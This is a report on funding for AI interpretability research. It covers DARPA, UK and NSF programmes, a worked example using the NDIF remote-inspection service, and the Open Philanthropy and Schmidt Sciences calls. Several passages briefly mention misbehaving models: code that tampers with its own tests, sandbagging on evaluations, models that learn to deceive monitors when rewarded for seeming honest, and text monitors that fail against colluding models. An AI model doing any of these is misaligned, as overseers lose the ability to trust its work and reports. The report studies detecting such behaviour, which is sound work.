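- **Scientific discovery.** They should find ways to judge AI-generated research when the AI knows more than human experts.

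Only the first is clearly about a model's internal computation. The work on automated explanations and agents could involve studying that computation, but the challenge on failures after many steps excludes it. The challenge on scientific discovery is mainly about checking results. If DARPA reports a single total for interpretability, much of that money may be for black-box research.

In a request for information, DARPA described university projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year, and said it expected to make several awards. GovSignals, which operates the application platform, gives a limit of $1.5 million for the first cycle on its website, *About AI Forge*. The limit includes overhead, and computing is additional.

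A one-year grant of $1.5 million would be large for the field, even after a high overhead charge. If a university added 50 per cent to its direct costs for overhead, $1 million would be left for research. David Bau's May 2024 grant from Open Philanthropy provided about $1 million after a 10 per cent overhead charge, but over two years.

To apply, a university submits a five-page abstract, and a governing council invites some of the applicants to a "Pitch Day". The winners have 12 months to do the work and must then demonstrate their results to the council. The lead researcher has to be a US citizen or permanent resident. Winners should normally release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so other researchers could use any new interpretability tools.

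Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, for one of the 15 challenges. This could be a serious obstacle for interpretability, because a university with three good groups in the field can put forward only one of them, and may choose a proposal on control or robustness instead. GovSignals expects a new cycle about every six months, so the other groups may have to wait.

DARPA also promises access to large-scale computing and frontier models. In the first cycle, applicants estimate the cloud computing or model credits they need. Credits for a text interface would be enough to study failures from a model's responses, but teams studying the internal causes of a decision may still need open-weight models.

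DARPA's main AI Forge page reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first cycle had closed to applications by then. DARPA's page still listed no awards in late October. Fifteen months after the Action Plan, the government had a detailed research agenda and many applicants, but it had not announced any AI Forge funding for interpretability research.

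### Grants from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, opened its first grant programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, in October 2024 with £4 million for the first round. The programme paid up to £200,000 per project for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI, rather than research on the internals of models.

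Interpretability is one of the research areas of the institute's Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with £15 million and offered up to £1 million per project. Canada's AI Safety Institute joined as a partner. In February 2026 the British government said a total of £27 million was available and announced the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. It did not publish a separate amount for interpretability.

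The £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, so at most £21.4 million comes from public and philanthropic sources. The true figure is lower because Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business also support the fund.

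## The National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared facility for inspecting large models

The clearest example of government funding for interpretability is a $9 million NSF award to Northeastern University, announced in May 2024. It pays for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs large open-weight models on processors in Illinois and lets researchers elsewhere read and change the models' activations over the internet. Inference here means running a trained model. David Bau, whose laboratory also received several grants from Open Philanthropy, directs the project.

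### Why so much research uses small models

In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, Bau says efficiency is why commercial services don't return activations. The companies build these services for customers, not for scientific experiments.

Open-weight models remove this obstacle, but the largest are hard to run. The 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, take up 810 gigabytes. Holding them requires eleven 80-gigabyte processors, and a server usually contains eight, so a laboratory would need two servers. It would also need someone who can split the model across both machines and get an experiment to work on the split model. The smallest model in the family, with 8 billion weights, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card.

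In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models and noted the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 61 per cent studied no model that scored above 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

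Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that a lack of hardware and engineering explains part of the gap. That is plausible, but researchers also choose small models because they are easier to understand. Redwood's account of how GPT-2 small chooses a name was incomplete, even though the model has only 12 layers. Free access to a 126-layer model would not have made the explanation easier to find.

### One experiment, step by step

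Suppose a researcher who has only a laptop wants to repeat the Eiffel Tower experiment with the Louvre on Llama 3.1 405B. She wants to know whether the activations for "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is located in the city of" will make the model complete "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Rome". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use this example with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

She installs NNsight, the project's free software library, and registers for an access key. NNsight downloads an outline of the model, with the name and size of every part but none of the weights. She then writes a few lines of Python to run both sentences through the model together, overwrite the sixth-layer activations for the end of "Louvre" with those for the end of "Colosseum", and save the final scores for the next word. The setting "remote=True" sends the work to NDIF. Without it, the same code would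 run on her own machine, so she can test it on a small model first.

Nothing has run yet. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight first turns her lines into a graph, a map of which operation needs which value. The model is already a graph of this kind, with a set of values V, such as the output of a layer, and a set of operations A, such as the layer itself. Her instructions form a second, much smaller graph with values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of connections join them:

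getters G ⊆ V × A′, setters S ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into one of her operations, and a setter carries her result back into one of the model's operations. In this experiment, the getter takes the output of the sixth layer, her operation copies the Colosseum's activations over the Louvre's, and the setter passes the altered output to the seventh layer.

The combined graph must not contain a loop. For instance, she could not insert the twentieth layer's output at the sixth layer in the same run, because the twentieth layer depends on the sixth. NNsight can also check the sizes of all the lists of numbers before she sends anything, which catches many mistakes.

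NNsight saves the graph as a text file and sends it to NDIF, where it queues for the right model. A model as large as Llama 3.1 405B is split across several processors, each of which holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph. When the model reaches the sixth layer, the system collects the slices of the activations, makes the swap on the complete list, and divides the result among the processors again. The model then runs to the end as usual.

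Only the values she marked for saving come back to her laptop. With Llama 3.1 8B, the swap changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome". In the larger model, the swap might have to be at a different layer, which she could find by trying each layer in turn. If she wanted the activations for one word at one layer, she would receive 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. To get the same numbers without NDIF, she would need a machine that can hold the 810 gigabytes of weights.

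A researcher can also send a probe's whole training loop as one request. NDIF runs the model repeatedly, adjusts the probe after each batch of text, and returns the trained probe without sending all the activations over the internet.

Another example shows how little code an intervention needs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a high value. The model then continued with "lie" instead of "truth". This demonstrates the software on one sentence and doesn't establish what those neurons do in other texts.

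### How strangers can share one model

Anthropic had already built Garçon, a tool that lets its own researchers inspect large models remotely. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher sends, so sharing one copy of a model would be unsafe, and each user needs a separate one. NDIF's graphs were meant to avoid the expense of separate copies. They contain a limited set of operations, and each intervention lasts only for its own run, so the next user finds the model unchanged.

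NNsight has since moved away from this design. According to the project's current guide, it compiles the researcher's code and runs it directly, pausing whenever the code needs a value that the model has not yet computed. This lets researchers use ordinary Python conditions, such as changing a layer only if its output is above some level. But if NDIF's servers run users' code in the same way, the limited graph no longer protects them from harmful code, and they need another safeguard.

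*vLLM-Lens*, which presents a competing tool, reports that the older approach's graphs were hard to debug. It also reports that the closest version of NNsight lacked one of the standard ways of splitting a model over several machines and did not support the latest models. NNsight is still changing quickly, and version 0.8.4 came out in November 2026.

### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the speed of NDIF with that of a research server reserved for one user. They timed activation swaps on 32 sentences from the name-choosing task that Redwood had studied.

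| Model | Run on | Time to load the model | Time for the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reserved server | 6.0 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NDIF | 0.5 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reserved server | 43.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B | NDIF | 0.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

NDIF saves loading time because the model is already in memory, but the swaps take longer because the request and results travel over the network. One batch on the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 3 seconds with NDIF and 46 seconds on the reserved server, including loading. If the researcher loads the model only once, the reserved server catches up after about 114 batches and is faster for longer runs.

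Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that remote execution shortens the run time for models with 3 billion weights or more. Their detailed results, for eight models with up to 66 billion weights, support this only if the run time includes loading the model. The swaps alone took longer on NDIF at every size. NDIF is therefore no faster for a group that already has the hardware and plans a long series of experiments. But most groups do not have a server that can hold a model with 70 billion weights, and a delay of half a second hardly matters to them.

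In a comparison with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a large model, NDIF was about as fast at running a model. It was much faster at swapping activations, because Petals has to send them to the researcher's computer and back for every change.

### The award

HigherGov, a website that tracks federal spending, lists the award as cooperative agreement 2408455. A cooperative agreement is a grant in which the agency stays closely involved in the work. This one runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028.

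NSF announced $9 million and commits it in stages. The amount formally committed, called the obligation, had risen from $1,609,400 to $6,191,643 when HigherGov last changed its record, on 12 August 2025. That was 69 per cent of the total, with less than a third of the term gone. NSF may have committed the remaining $2.8 million since.

The award counts as a named grant because the facility exists to let scientists study the internals of models. Adding the obligated amount to the $3,769,707 in named grants counted so far gives $9,961,350. If NSF commits the full $9 million, the total will be $12,769,707. Either way, this federal award is larger than all the named philanthropic grants in the count combined.

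Philanthropy also contributed to the project. In their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy for supporting six of them, including Bau and Sam Marks, and Manifund's regrantors for supporting a seventh. The paper first appeared in July 2024, less than three months after the federal award began, so at least some of the software must predate the award. Before NSF paid to turn the idea into a national service, private grants had probably helped pay the people who showed that it could work.

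### The computer in Illinois and the university network

Northeastern writes the software, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois provides the processors. The original plan relied on DeltaAI, a computer for AI research that had not yet opened when NSF made the award (NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*). NDIF now describes its hardware as part of Delta, an NSF-funded computer at NCSA. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200 processors and six servers with four A40 processors each, for a total of 32.

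According to HigherGov's record, Northeastern does not plan to pass any of the award to other institutions. NSF therefore seems to pay for the Illinois processors through its separate support for NCSA, and the facility costs the public more than $9 million.

Some users come through the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges organised by the think tank New America. The network helps develop NDIF's training programme, which consists of online lessons, course materials and workshops around the country. Northeastern hopes that students who attend will then help colleagues at their own institutions. For people who don't write code, NDIF offers Workbench, a website where they can run experiments.

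Many of these users may work on subjects other than AI safety. NSF expects the facility to be useful in computing, medicine, neuroscience, linguistics and the humanities. A linguist studying how a model represents grammar would not obviously fit a call for alignment research, but she can register for an NDIF key.

### Models and users

NDIF first opened its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, to a small group of researchers, who applied by the end of December 2024 and received free access in exchange for helping to find problems. In autumn 2025 NDIF recruited testers for a way to load other models on request. It now also offers this service for copies of a model saved at different points in its training, which would suit research on how structures develop inside a network (NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*).

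By mid-2026, NDIF labelled Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, as "warm". Hot models probably stay in memory, while warm ones have to be loaded before use. Some such arrangement is necessary because the server's eight H200 processors have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for either warm model but not both. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes, and DeepSeek R1 needs about 670 in the compact format its developer released.

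These large models were also at least 17 months old by June 2026. NDIF has narrowed the gap in size that its founders measured, but a facility that hosts a few fixed models will fall behind unless its staff keep adding new ones. Loading models on request should help, as long as they fit into the available memory.

NDIF advertises more than 110 papers, but this number covers work with either the facility or the NNsight library, which anyone can run on their own hardware. It lists 32 papers under research that uses NDIF itself. Some of these may have used the facility for convenience, with a model that would have fit on the researchers' own machines. NDIF does not separately count the papers that depended on the facility because they studied models too large for their laboratories' hardware.

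The findings are also harder to trace than the number of papers. *NDIF*, a conference abstract about the project, gives one example, research on how models represent the same concept in different languages, but does not report what the researchers found or whether they needed a very large model. For now, there is good evidence that NDIF works and that people use it, but much less that it has led to discoveries that would have been impossible without it.

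### One facility or many grants

NSF's award comes to $2.25 million a year. The same money would support about four laboratories, each with its own researchers and computing budget, at the annual rate of Open Philanthropy's May 2024 grant to Bau.

The usual argument for sharing is that hardware is expensive. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* calls it "prohibitively expensive" for every scientist to run a separate copy of a large model. That is true of copies that run all year, but researchers can rent hardware for only the hours they need. One group of independent researchers expected to pay $1.19 an hour for a processor. At that price, the 16 processors in two servers cost about $19 an hour, or $167,000 a year. A group that needs 200 hours would pay about $3,800, so $2.25 million would cover almost 600 such groups, or nearly 300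 at twice the hourly price.

The engineering is a better reason to share, because laboratories with separate grants would each have to solve the same problems. They would have to divide the model among the processors, keep it running, and make swaps and probes work on a model in pieces. Arjun Guha, one of the professors leading the project with Bau, points out that commercial systems for running models help little with this, because scientific experiments use the models so differently.

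NDIF's value can be estimated roughly by supposing that each group would otherwise spend three months of an engineer's time setting up a large model. At $200,000 a year, which is what an employee cost Apollo in 2023, that time would cost $50,000. NDIF would then repay NSF's $2.25 million if it saved 45 groups this work each year. The true break-even number is higher, because this estimate leaves out the Illinois processors. It also assumes that those groups would have studied large models anyway, when many would have used a smaller one.

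Sharing has other advantages that are hard to price. A swap takes a few seconds, and other people can use the processors while the researcher thinks about the result, which may take an hour. A second group can check a finding by running the same experiment on the same model. A student with no grant can try an idea on a model with 405 billion weights, whereas several of the small grants on Manifund paid for little more than a single processor.

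Free software that made the engineering easy would weaken the case for a central facility. vLLM-Lens can already split a model across several servers and apply more than one interpretability method at once. Groups that can afford processors may soon be able to do without NDIF, but others would still need it or a grant to rent them.

### Closed models, queues and borders

NDIF's users still cannot inspect Claude, Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that companies could run the NDIF software themselves. An outside researcher would send an experiment and receive activations, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. Bau Lab traces this idea, known as structured access, to Bucknall and colleagues. It is technically possible, but a company would have to accept the risk that outsiders might use what they learn to get around its safeguards. Fiotto-Kaufman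 and colleagues also warn that access to internals can help people exploit a model's weaknesses. A government could require companies to provide such access, or a funder could pay for it, but NSF's award gives Northeastern no power over the labs.

Capacity is also limited. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested the original system by simulating up to 100 people using Llama 3.1 8B at once on a single processor. The system handled one request at a time, so the typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. If each request takes half a second, the last of 100 users waits about 50 seconds. That is tolerable, but the test requests were tiny, each reading one layer for at most 24 words. A few people training probes on a large model could delay everyone else for much longer. The developers planned to shorten the queue by letting several users share a single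 run of the model.

According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, researchers need a US affiliation or a US collaborator to use the publicly funded processors. Three of the six professors whom Open Philanthropy funded under interpretability in 2022 work in Canada or Israel, so they would need a US collaborator. They can use the NNsight library without one, but they have to find their own hardware.

### Depending on federal money

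The announced total for an award is not guaranteed. According to HigherGov, NSF had raised its commitment to another cooperative agreement with Northeastern from $2,000,000 to $8,950,000, but that agreement ended on 2 May 2025, almost 15 months early. It also appeared on the list of cancelled awards published by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. NDIF's agreement was still in force three months later, when HigherGov last updated its record of that agreement.

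Political support for the project has so far survived a change of government. In 2024 NSF's programme director for NDIF linked it to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. By 2026 NSF was presenting NDIF as one of the successes of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, and describing NAIRR as in line with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (*NAIRR at 2 years*).

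NDIF has not announced who will pay for it after April 2028. NAIRR is a natural candidate, because NSF wants to turn the pilot into a permanent national service and NDIF already uses some of its resources. But NAIRR mainly provides computing, data and training, so it could probably replace NDIF's processors more easily than it could pay the three software engineers on NDIF's staff list, who keep the models running and adapt the software to new ones.

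A philanthropic funder could afford to take over NDIF's funding. The $2.25 million a year is less than 2 per cent of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025, though a new funder might also have to pay for the processors. The code for NDIF's servers is free to download, so another university could start a similar service with its own engineers and hardware.

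## Calls that require interpretability to beat simpler methods

A researcher who uses NDIF to change a model's activations may find that rewriting the prompt would have produced the same result. Open Philanthropy's 2021 conditions for interpretability projects did not require comparisons with simpler methods like this. In February 2025, it required such comparisons for one of its preferred research topics. A year later, Schmidt Sciences opened a pilot programme for interpretability tools that outperform methods without access to a model's weights.

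### The 2025 call

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, or more if the applications were good enough. The $40 million was about 2.4 times the published total of the 2021 call. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, but the 300-word opening form stayed available until 15 July, mainly for people whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit.

Open Philanthropy called this partly an experiment to find out how much demand there was for funding. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker there, wrote in an online discussion that a shortage of staff had held back technical safety grants, but that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

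Open Philanthropy starred its eight favourites among the call's 21 research areas and put a dagger on three where proposals would face a high bar. Of the seven areas under model transparency, only the most practical, applications of white-box techniques, had a star.

### Seven areas under model transparency

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the detailed guide for applicants, lists several uses for white-box techniques. Researchers could use a model's internals to change its behaviour, to find inputs that make it misbehave, or to make it show its full abilities on a test it might otherwise fail on purpose. They could also try to remove knowledge so thoroughly that even someone with access to the weights could not recover it.

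A second area was activation monitoring, which uses probes to catch a model misbehaving while it runs. Researchers had already trained probes to detect false statements, answers to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and code that tampers with its own tests. As far as Open Philanthropy knew, none of this work had yet proved useful for realistic oversight. It preferred probes that detect something about a model's own output, such as a lie it is about to tell, over probes that classify the text it is given.

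In its call for work on finding features, Open Philanthropy considered sparse autoencoders a significant breakthrough but listed several problems with them. They leave persistent errors that seem to matter, some of their features may still mix several meanings, and others may not be the most basic units. Many researchers were already adjusting the method's formulas, as Glen Taggart did with ProLU, which changed how an autoencoder calculates the strength of a feature. Well-motivated adjustments could still qualify, but other things being equal, Open Philanthropy was more likely to fund something substantially different. Applicants had to name the blind spot they wanted to address.

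Sparse autoencoders are designed to find features that are active only occasionally, so they may poorly represent information that is always relevant, such as a word's position in the text. They may also miss features that a model stores nonlinearly, or split a general feature into many very specific ones. Open Philanthropy also welcomed attempts to break down a model's weights instead of its activations, the approach Apollo was pursuing.

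A powerful probe can learn to recognise a property that the model doesn't represent. To check for this, Open Philanthropy suggested training the same probe on shuffled labels, or on activations from a suitably randomised model. Suppose a probe is right 90 per cent of the time on the real model and 88 per cent on the randomised one. Its accuracy then depends little on what the real model learned, so it reveals little about that model.

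Open Philanthropy's call treated toy models, small networks that imitate some aspect of a large one, as a separate research area. Researchers had fully reverse engineered a few, and one of these had become a standard test for new methods. Open Philanthropy worried that the field might develop methods that suit only this network and similar ones. It wanted explanations of a wider range of toy models, such as networks that update probabilities as evidence arrives, and it wanted these projects to eventually connect to language models.

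Open Philanthropy also sought better benchmarks. One way to test an interpretability method is to build networks that carry out a known algorithm and see whether the method can recover it. An existing benchmark of this kind gave each step of the algorithm to a separate component, so a method that can untangle several computations inside one component would have no advantage there, although understanding real networks probably requires that ability. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted test networks that leave more of the internal structure to training.

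The remaining two areas were about making models easier to understand in the first place. In "externalizing reasoning", researchers would train small models that can do little in a single pass but much more when they write out long chains of thought. This work studies readable output and doesn't require examining activations, so some funding for model transparency goes to research other than interpretability.

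Open Philanthropy marked more transparent architectures with a dagger. It wrote that the subject had an "intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and admitted that it might lack the expertise to tell good proposals from bad ones. Applicants had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights, and to show that it was easier to interpret than a conventional one. Open Philanthropy had supported Alex Tamkin's attempt at a new architecture two years earlier.

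### Choosing a baseline

Open Philanthropy required applicants who proposed a practical use of white-box techniques to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for the task. It mentioned prompting and finetuning as baselines for steering a model. Finetuning changes the weights but doesn't require knowing what any particular weight does.

The right baseline for a probe depends on how much labelled data is available. With plenty of labelled examples, a researcher should finetune the model as a classifier and see whether the probe does better. If labels are scarce, she might compare the probe with a model prompted to look for the same behaviour. A probe takes much less compute to run than either baseline, because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

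A white-box method can help by catching cases that a simpler method misses, even if it performs worse on its own. Suppose a model gives 10,000 honest answers and 100 deceptive ones. A second model reads the answers and catches 80 of the deceptive ones, with 100 false alarms. A probe catches only 70, also with 100 false alarms. If 15 of those 70 are among the 20 that the second model missed, the two together catch 95.

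Together, the probe and the second model also raise up to 200 false alarms, so the researcher should loosen the second model's threshold until it raises 200 by itself. If it then catches 85 deceptive answers, the probe has added 10, and if it catches 95, the probe has added nothing. Open Philanthropy sensibly allows combinations, but a researcher who ignores the extra false alarms can make almost any detector look useful.

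### The results behind the requirement

Open Philanthropy thought that interpretability had so far had few real uses and had seldom beaten black-box methods. It cited two unfavourable comparisons.

The first concerned steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to change its behaviour. Durmus and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to make a model less biased. According to Open Philanthropy, this method did not outperform prompt engineering, although in principle it should give finer control than a prompt because a researcher can adjust a single feature and leave the rest alone.

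Wu and Hilton studied behaviour too rare to find by random testing. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a certain code word appears, and one in a million ordinary inputs contains it. A researcher who tests 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly see nothing. With importance sampling, she deliberately chooses inputs that make the behaviour more common, then corrects for this choice:

estimated probability = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all inputs x that cause the behaviour

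N is the number of inputs she tests, p(x) is the probability of an input in ordinary use, and q(x) is its probability in her test. If she puts the code word into one input in ten and changes nothing else, about 100 of 1,000 tests will show the behaviour. Each of those 100 counts as one in a million divided by one in ten, or 0.00001. They add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the right answer, one in a million.

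The white-box alternative, activation extrapolation, uses the statistical pattern of a model's activations to estimate how often they would take values that lead to the behaviour. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling, which Open Philanthropy classes as a black-box technique, worked better than activation extrapolation.

Open Philanthropy was still more enthusiastic about improving activation extrapolation than importance sampling, even though importance sampling had performed better. Importance sampling works only if the researcher can find inputs that trigger the behaviour. In the invented example, she could do this because she knew the code word. If a behaviour has complicated preconditions, she might never find such an input, but activation extrapolation might still give an estimate.

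Two comparisons are not much evidence about a whole field. Open Philanthropy reports each in a single sentence, without the size of the difference, and "did not outperform" could mean a tie. The results still justify requiring a comparison with simpler methods, since we can't assume that looking inside a model gives an advantage.

Other results are mixed. ROME edited facts better than finetuning did. Marks and colleagues used features to correct a gender-biased classifier, and the same data had no examples that ordinary finetuning could have used to separate gender from the intended label. But when Redwood looked for hidden triggers, it had more success with simple methods than with interpretability.

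Lovis Heindrich's study of answerable questions is also a negative result, but it supports a narrower conclusion, because the probes that did as well as his sparse autoencoder features also used the model's activations. The study is evidence against paying for a sparse autoencoder when a probe works as well, but it gives no reason to think that a researcher with access only to text would have done as well.

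Probes are also the main positive evidence in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call for proposals. Schmidt Sciences considers probes trained on labelled examples the best current method for detecting deceptive behaviour, but concedes that nobody has a detector that works for all kinds of deception. Apollo's early results with probes fit this description.

Schmidt Sciences also cites three promising results on steering. Researchers have made models more truthful in situations unlike those in their training, and have finetuned models to change only interpretable features. They have also reduced deception by rewarding a model when a monitor judges it honest. This last method needs particular care because a model can earn the same reward by becoming honest or by learning to deceive in ways the monitor misses. Researchers can't tell which happened from the training monitor's scores, so they need another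 test.

The evidence is stronger against sparse autoencoders as practical tools than against white-box methods in general. It also shows that a white-box method may succeed with little understanding of the model. For example, a probe can detect a lie even when no one knows how the model produced it.

### Schmidt Sciences' pilot

Before its interpretability pilot, Schmidt Sciences announced 27 AI safety projects in February 2025 on ways of testing and evaluating language models, with an average grant of about $370,000 (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). The pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, and applicants could also ask to use the foundation's computing resources. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) advertised the pilot to the university's science faculty on 25 March, with a deadline of 26 May.

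The pilot covers only deceptive behaviour by language models. Schmidt Sciences defines a model as deceptive when its words or actions conflict with its internal representation of the facts or of the best thing to do. The foundation's examples include leaving out relevant information, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, tampering with evidence, and making misleading claims about the model's own abilities.

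This definition gives interpretability an obvious role but makes the research harder to check. Suppose a model reads that a meeting is on Wednesday and tells the user it is on Tuesday. It may have made a mistake, or it may represent the right day internally and give the wrong one anyway, and the output is the same in both cases. To train a probe to tell them apart, a researcher needs examples she already knows are lies. She can get some by instructing a model to lie, but a probe trained on those may only detect the instruction.

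Schmidt Sciences wants tools that detect such behaviour and ways to steer models away from it. Both should work in realistic cases and outperform baselines that do not need access to weights. For steering, it hopes for methods that beat both prompting and ordinary finetuning. This goes further than Open Philanthropy's 2025 condition, which asked for a fair comparison. But a pilot project can still produce a useful result if its method performs worse, because Schmidt Sciences is also interested in showing where finetuning consistently beats any steering method based on interpretability.

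Research on how to train sparse autoencoders is out of scope unless the researchers test its effect on monitoring or steering. An autoencoder that represents activations more accurately with fewer features is not enough.

Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* also describes a planned contest between red and blue teams on detecting deceptive reasoning or communication. The blue teams will have to find deceptive behaviours they don't know about in advance. This would be a much better test than a dataset of labelled lies, since a team couldn't design its detector around behaviours it already knew about.

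The contest would also return to Chris Olah's main concern in 2021, the problems that nobody has thought to test for. To show that access to the model's internals made the difference, the organisers would need some blue teams that could see only its text. Schmidt Sciences does not mention such teams. Without them, a blue team could win by asking the model clever questions, and interpretability would get the credit. The foundation's programme page does not give a date for the contest.

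### From explaining a network to catching a lie

| | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Translate a whole network into algorithms people can understand | Use internals for realistic tasks and find better ways to study them | Detect and reduce deceptive behaviour |
| Unit of progress | A feature or circuit with a rigorous explanation | A white-box method that helps with a task, or progress on a known weakness | A detector or steering method that works in realistic cases |
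| Required evidence | An explanation that matches the network's weights | For applications and probes, a comparison with strong baselines | Better results than methods without access to weights |
| Excluded or discouraged | Unusual architectures; methods that find only what researchers expect | New architectures; small changes to sparse autoencoders | Interpretability research without a test on deceptive behaviour |

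Later calls widened the scope in some ways and narrowed it in others. In 2025 Open Philanthropy welcomed work on toy models, which hardly fitted Olah's condition about standard networks. Schmidt Sciences then excluded capability elicitation, adversarial robustness and general-purpose auditing unless researchers also measure the effect on deceptive behaviour. Open Philanthropy had invited work related to the first two a year earlier, and auditing was the purpose of Olah's programme.

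In a hypothetical proposal, a university group asks for $600,000 over two years to explain one middle layer of a standard open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. It will train a sparse autoencoder with a new objective, describe what activates each feature, and check whether the weights from the layer below produce the features that the group's theory predicts. It will not decide beforehand which behaviours to look for.

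Olah would probably have liked this proposal because the network is standard, the method can find unexpected algorithms, and the group will test its explanation against the weights. It covers only one layer, a small part of the model, but he put rigour before coverage. The proposal is out of scope under the 2026 text because it has a new objective for sparse autoencoders and no test on deception.

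The group could qualify by, for example, reserving six months to build a lie detector from its features and compare it with an ordinary probe and with a second model that reads the text. Suppose the group's explanation of the layer is right, but at the same rate of false alarms the detector catches 82 per cent of lies and the second model catches 88 per cent. The project would be a success by the standards of 2021, but a negative result by those of 2026 unless the detector and the second model together do better than the second model alone.

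Under the 2025 call, the project would have needed a black-box baseline if the group had presented it as an application. If the group had presented it as a new way of finding features, it would not have needed that baseline, but the group would have had to explain which weakness of sparse autoencoders it was addressing and why its new objective was more than a small change.

### What baseline tests do to basic science

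A correct explanation of a network may have no immediate use. If funders pay only for methods that already beat prompting, researchers will choose tasks where they can beat it within a grant period, and nobody will be paid for the slower work that later methods depend on. The comparison is also uneven because AI companies spend heavily on making models follow instructions, so prompting improves with each new model at no cost to the researcher who uses it as a baseline.

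The history of sparse autoencoders supports this worry to some extent. When Olah raised the idea of "unfolding" superposition in 2021, it had no practical use, and a funder who insisted on a baseline comparison would probably have turned it down. Later work on the same problem produced the features that Marks and colleagues used to correct their classifier. But researchers also spent a good deal of effort improving autoencoders on autoencoder-specific metrics before it was clear that they could beat a simple probe.

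Current tests may also understate the future value of white-box methods. Open Philanthropy expects probes to have an advantage when the system reading a model's output is weaker than the model or is colluding with it. A text monitor that catches 88 per cent of clumsy lies today could do much worse on lies from a more capable model. Researchers can test this, for example, by using a much smaller model as the text monitor and measuring how quickly it falls behind the probe.

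The argument for baselines is that interpretability researchers have trouble recognising when their work has failed. Open Philanthropy points to a longstanding lack of agreement on how to measure progress and what counts as evidence for a claim about a model's internals. Redwood's researchers thought earlier papers had misled them about how much the field understood. A plausible explanation of a feature can survive for years if no one has to use it. A researcher who has to steer a model with that feature and compare the result with a one-sentence prompt may learn within weeks that something is wrong.

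Open Philanthropy also invited research on why interpretability techniques fail. It expected many of the safety goals it listed to be beyond current techniques, because the explanations those techniques produced were not faithful enough. A 2025 proposal to study why steering performs worse than prompting would have fitted the call well.

Both funders left some room for more basic work. Open Philanthropy did not require a black-box baseline in its areas on toy models and features. Alongside its pilot, Schmidt Sciences ran a larger call on the Science of Trustworthy AI, with up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones. The call's research agenda includes how training shapes a model's internal representations, when these resemble beliefs or goals, and when changing features or circuits works better than training on behaviour.

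That programme is still about the risks of advanced AI, and applicants need some baselines. Schmidt Sciences says common reasons that proposals fail include vague methods, without concrete experiments and baselines, and not stating what people would learn if the project did not work. The group with the 8-billion-weight model might have a chance there if it could connect its layer to a question about misalignment.

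Comparison with a baseline is the right way to test whether a method is useful, but a claim that an explanation is true is better tested directly, as Redwood's researchers did when they removed parts of their name circuit and compared the result with the full model. The 2025 call mostly reflected this difference. The pilot applies one standard to all claims, which is reasonable for a small programme with a single practical aim but would do real damage if every funder did the same. The choice of standard could matter more in future, because Schmidt Sciences has said that meaningful progress in the pilot may lead to a significantly larger investment.

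### The awards

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a list of awards from the 2025 call, as it did in 2022, so the awards have to be identified from individual announcements. The clearest case is a two-year project on AI models that learn to mislead their human supervisors. According to George Washington University's *New Research Aims to Curb Deception in AI Systems* (2026), Coefficient Giving awarded $820,000 to Shi Feng's laboratory at the university and $680,000 to Kianté Brantley at Harvard through a request for proposals on technical AI safety, which was almost certainly the 2025 call.

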